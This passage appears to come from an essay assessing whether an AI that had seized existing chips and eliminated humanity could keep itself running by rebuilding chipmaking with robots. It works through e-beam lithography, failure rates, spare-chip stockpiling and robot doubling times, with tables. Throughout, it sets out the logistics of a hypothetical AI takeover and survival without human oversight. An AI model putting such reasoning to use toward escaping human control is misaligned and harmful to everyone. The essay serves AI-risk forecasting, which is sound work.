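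Many beams also need a lot of data. *Lossless Layout Image Compression Algorithms for Electron-Beam Direct-Write Lithography* (2015) gives the difficulty of supplying the pattern to all the beams as one reason such machines weren't ready for mass production. Drawing a wafer in an hour with dots 5 nanometres wide takes about 100 gigabytes of data a second. That seems manageable for someone with millions of AI chips, since a single H100 can exchange data with its neighbours nine times as fast.

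### How many chips the holder would have to make

The price explains why no company has tried this. A standard EUV scanner sells for about $180 million, according to LaPedus. A dedicated single-beam machine costs more than $1 million, so 2.2 million of them would cost over $2 trillion, more than 10,000 times the price of one scanner.

But a holder without rivals doesn't need to match a scanner's output. Suppose it has 10 million H100-equivalents and loses 4% of them a year, the rate suggested by the errors on the Titan supercomputer. It needs 400,000 new ones a year to replace them. If two-thirds of the processors on a wafer work, the wafer gives about 20 Blackwell accelerators, or 46 H100-equivalents. The holder therefore needs about 8,700 wafers a year, or about one an hour.

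Each wafer might have 80 patterned layers, perhaps 20 of them very fine. The holder would need about 200,000 single beams to pattern those 20. Alternatively, it could use about 140 machines as fast as Mapper's for all 80 layers, if it could make their beams narrow enough and align the layers. Either option would be far less daunting than one that needed square kilometres of warehouses.

The same calculation makes existing EUV scanners more attractive. One scanner could print all the fine layers in a little over two hours a day, and more than 300 are in use worldwide. A holder with undamaged factories would probably do better by keeping one scanner running with parts from the others than by building thousands of electron-beam machines. Byrnes's proposal would be most useful if the scanners were gone, or if nobody could work out how to repair them.

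### The rest of the factory

Lithography only draws the pattern. Byrnes's example does not make the other steps any easier: depositing films, etching them, implanting atoms that change how silicon conducts, polishing the wafer between layers, and purifying the silicon, gases and chemicals.

Making only one wafer an hour would help, because the holder could manage with a few machines of each kind and tolerate slow ones. But it would still need nearly every type of machine, pump, valve and chemical that a large factory uses. It would also need machines to make the parts for those machines. An electron-beam machine, for instance, needs vacuum pumps, high-voltage supplies, precise lenses and a table that moves the wafer with errors of a few nanometres.

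An accelerator also needs memory and packaging. The holder might take ordinary memory chips from abandoned computers and phones, though these would be much slower than high-bandwidth memory and require a different processor design. Packaging is probably easier, since its wiring is coarser and existing electron-beam machines can draw it.

Byrnes accepts that an AI would need a long time to get a chip industry running. His proposed shortcut removes the best-known obstacle, and it is reasonable to expect an AI to find more shortcuts. Nobody has worked out how short a complete list of machines and materials could be, so there is little basis for saying whether the job would take 5 years or 50.

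### Whether older designs would do

The holder could make production easier by settling for chips with larger transistors. eeNews Europe's *AI report compares 5nm and earlier node wafer costs* cites a comparison from CSET's *AI Chips*: Nvidia's P100, a 16-nanometre chip, has 15 billion transistors, while a hypothetical 5-nanometre chip of the same size would have 90.7 billion. *AI Chips* warns that doing the same AI work on older or general-purpose chips can cost tens to thousands of times more.

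The penalty is smaller for a specialised chip. Nvidia made the V100 with a 12-nanometre process that didn't need EUV. Nvidia's specifications list the V100 at about 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 300 watts, and the H100 at about 990 trillion on 700 watts. Eight V100s do the work of one H100 and use 3.4 times as much power.

To make up for 400,000 lost H100s a year, the holder would need 3.2 million V100s, which would take about nine wafers an hour instead of one. Once it had replaced its whole stock, the chips would draw 24 gigawatts instead of 7. The extra 17 gigawatts is the average output of roughly 200 million solar panels. An AI in a hurry would struggle to supply that much power, but one with decades to spare could do so or get by with less computing power. Better software could also offset the extra power demand, in a little over a year if efficiency tripled annually, which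 is at the low end of the estimates.

Coarse chips would probably be enough to keep an AI running. The chip factory could be simpler, but the power stations and wafer plants would need to be much bigger, and someone or something would have to build them.

### Robots that build robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates how fast an AI-run industry could grow. It calls itself a rough research note and describes three stages:

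1. AI directs human workers through cameras and earpieces. Individual workers produce about twice as much, companies run about three times as well, and twice as many people do manual work, for a total gain of roughly tenfold.
2. Robots do all the physical work, including making more robots and factories.
3. Very small machines build things on the scale of atoms.

The first stage needs the existing workers but no new robots, so a holder that had killed everyone would have to start at the second.

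For the second stage, Forethought tentatively estimates that the number of robots could double in about a year. One of its two methods uses figures for American manufacturers, which added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and machines. (The note prints billions, evidently by mistake.) If they had made only more buildings and machines, they would have doubled their capital in about two years. Forethought thinks superhuman AI management could make this two to four times faster, so that doubling would take a year or less.

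The second method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night as well as a very good worker would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. But the robots would also have to build new factories, and rushing makes construction much more expensive, so Forethought lengthens the estimate to one or two years. Forethought then halves that estimate because AI would replace the expensive human thinking that goes into making a robot.

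Both methods assume that robots can already do every physical job. They also measure in dollars, which treats all machines as interchangeable. An industry could double its output of motors and steel every year and still be unable to make a working etching machine. Forethought acknowledges that one hard-to-make type of equipment could hold back everything else. It also gives two different estimates, about a year in the main text and "a few years" at the end of the appendix. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

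Growth could speed up later. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles, based on how costs have fallen in other industries. It thinks doublings could eventually take days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Those examples show that living things can physically multiply that fast, but not that a chip industry could be built to do the same.

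### How many robots there are to start with

The starting number matters as much as the growth rate. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. If that continued through 2026, the world would have about 85,000 by the end of the year. Denain and Rivière consider the trend unreliable because the numbers are small and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Robotic arms are a more mature product, with about 570,000 made in 2025, but their output takes eight years to double.

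The table shows how long it would take to reach 20 million capable robots, roughly enough to replace the tens of millions of people Cotra and Lee think AI now depends on.

| Robots at the start | Doubling every year | Every 2 years | Every 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85,000 | 8 years | 16 years | 47 years |
| 1 million | 4 years | 9 years | 26 years |
| 10 million | 1 year | 2 years | 6 years |

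An AI that killed everyone at the end of 2026 would be in the first row, with robots that can't do much useful work. A few years could make a big difference. In one of Denain and Rivière's scenarios, robots suddenly become very useful at the end of 2027. The two think manufacturers could then clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The main shortage would be precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Existing reducer factories could supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if all their output went to humanoids.

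These estimates assume that ordinary people run the factories, and people need time to build a new industry. In the Second World War, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with huge government spending, and chipmaking is far more complicated.

Counting humanoids may be misleading, though. *Toward deep automation*, an essay in the engineer Eric Drexler's newsletter AI Prospects, argues that humanoids are a poor fit for mass production because they are slow, clumsy and expensive. If a product needs 1,000 motions, a chain of 1,000 simple devices can perform one motion each. If each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the chain produces 1,000 times as much for the same money. According to the essay, AI is likely to help most by designing these devices and programming the machine tools that make their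 parts.

Drexler's argument applies well to Byrnes's proposal. A factory making 200,000 identical electron-beam machines could use long chains of simple devices for much of the work, whereas ASML makes too few EUV scanners to do so. The holder would still need more flexible robots to install and fix the machines and to handle whatever the designers hadn't foreseen.

### Why Cotra and Lee disagree

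Cotra expects self-sufficient AI within about ten years, having called it plausible within 5 to 10 years in January 2026. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance that it happens within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never does. They explain their reasons to Asterisk.

Lee's first reason is the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force. Robots can dance, but they have trouble picking up something fragile. Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware. If so, better AI could make existing robots much more useful very quickly. She doesn't know why nobody has built a good robot hand. Building one might be impossible with present technology, or just unprofitable.

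Lee worries even more about durability. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. A robot whose elbow motor wears out every week isn't worth buying. He also thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Six years before the interview, he saw delivery robots working well on a university campus and expected them to be everywhere soon, but they still weren't.

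Cotra replies that if the bodies are good enough and output is doubling each year, people should extrapolate the trend, as they do for solar panels. She also expects companies to automate physical work and software at the same time.

Some of Lee's reasons apply less to an AI that has already got rid of people. Lee expects companies to keep paying people to do the last few percent of a job, but an AI with no people to hire would build a humanoid robot or redesign the job. Lee says that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if the world's machines had bigger knobs. His doubts about repair still apply in full, because another robot would have to fix every robot that breaks. The AI would also have lost the people who were improving the robots.

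### Barely managing without people

In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three milestones in automation. An industry reaches *adequacy* when machines could keep it producing something, even if badly, without any humans. It reaches *parity* when losing the AI would slow progress more than losing all the people. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the people would increase output.

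Cotra applies adequacy, parity and supremacy to AI research and to AI production, by which she means everything from power stations to the companies that make tools for chip factories. Farming shows how demanding even adequacy is. Farmers have far more machines than in the year 1000, but if everyone stopped working, the harvest would still be zero. Cotra thinks AI research may be close to adequacy. She expects research to reach parity a couple of years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year. AI production would follow as the resulting AIs learned physical skills and companies built enough machines for them to operate.

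Adequacy could be enough for an AI that holds the chips but has lost its workers. Suppose its new factories make only 100,000 H100-equivalents a year and 4% of its chips fail each year. A stock of 10 million would shrink toward 2.5 million, the level at which failures equal production. The AI could use the remaining chips to improve the factories. Parity and supremacy matter much more to an AI that has to compete with people.

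AI production might reach adequacy without anyone knowing. Cotra points out that no company would hand over its research to AIs that could barely do it, and the same is surely true of a $20 billion chip factory. She would like someone to map how much of TSMC's physical work machines already do, but no such map seems to be public. Chipmakers' automation plans include little about the smaller suppliers their factories depend on.

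### Comparing the two clocks

The table shows how much of a stock of 10 million H100-equivalents would still work when a new chip industry was ready. The last row assumes that chips start to wear out after six years.

| Annual failure rate | Industry ready after 3 years | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.7 million | 9.0 million | 7.4 million |
| 4% | 8.8 million | 6.6 million | 2.9 million |
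| 9% | 7.5 million | 3.9 million | 590,000 |
| 20% | 5.1 million | 1.1 million | 12,000 |
| 4% for six years, then 20% | 8.8 million | 3.2 million | 37,000 |

TSMC needs about three years to build one fab with experienced staff and willing suppliers. A holder of seized chips could hope to be that quick only if it had captured most of the supply chain intact and already had millions of capable robots, in which case chip failures would hardly matter.

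Ten years is more plausible for a holder that started with a million good robots and had to learn much of the work. By then it would still have at least a million H100-equivalents, even with bad cooling and hardly any maintenance. AI Impacts' argument that an AI would not outlast its chips therefore looks weak over ten years, unless the AI needs nearly all of its computing power to keep running.

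If the holder runs every chip, the number still working after 30 years depends heavily on the failure rate. If it runs 1 million and keeps the other 9 million as spares, it would have enough spares to replace failed chips for 100 years at an annual failure rate of 9%, or for 45 years at 20%. Nobody has stored AI chips for that long, so this plan is risky.

Making chips without the present supply chain also requires an AI that can rebuild an industry with a million H100s. Those chips could run about 2 million copies of a human-level AI by Cotra's central estimate, but fewer than 7,000 by the Metaculus median of 150 H100s per copy. Robots need computing power as well. If each robot needed a whole H100 to control its hands in real time, a million chips could control only a million robots. If each needed a twentieth of an H100, the chips could control 20 million robots, but no computing power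 would be left for planning.

The holder is therefore most likely to succeed if it has no armed opponents, starts with at least a million robots that can repair one another, and can run its AI on modest hardware. In that case, chips that last ten years are enough. If it starts with 2026 robots, even very durable chips might not be enough, because the robots would break down long before they could build their replacements.

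### If atoms could be assembled directly

Molecular nanotechnology would make most of this comparison irrelevant. A machine that could copy itself and assemble materials atom by atom might build computers without mines, fabs or humanoid robots. Living things are the best evidence that something like this is possible, since bacteria copy themselves in hours and brains are computers that grow from food and oxygen. Byrnes suggests that an AI might eventually grow brain-like computers in vats tended by robots.

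Cotra isn't willing to give this path a very low probability. She imagines a superintelligent AI directing people and robots in laboratory work until it has small, partly biological machines that reproduce. Lee thinks a clever enough AI would probably find a way, but that this could require an entirely different kind of technology and decades of development.

Brains are weaker evidence than they seem that computing hardware could be made without chip factories. Evolution took billions of years to produce them, and they can't run a seized AI's software. Designing an artificial equivalent would take experiments, and faster thinking wouldn't make cells grow faster. Forethought places nanotechnology last of its three stages, after robot factories have transformed the economy, but says AI might develop it sooner. An AI that had such technology before the takeover would have little reason to seize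 anyone's chips.
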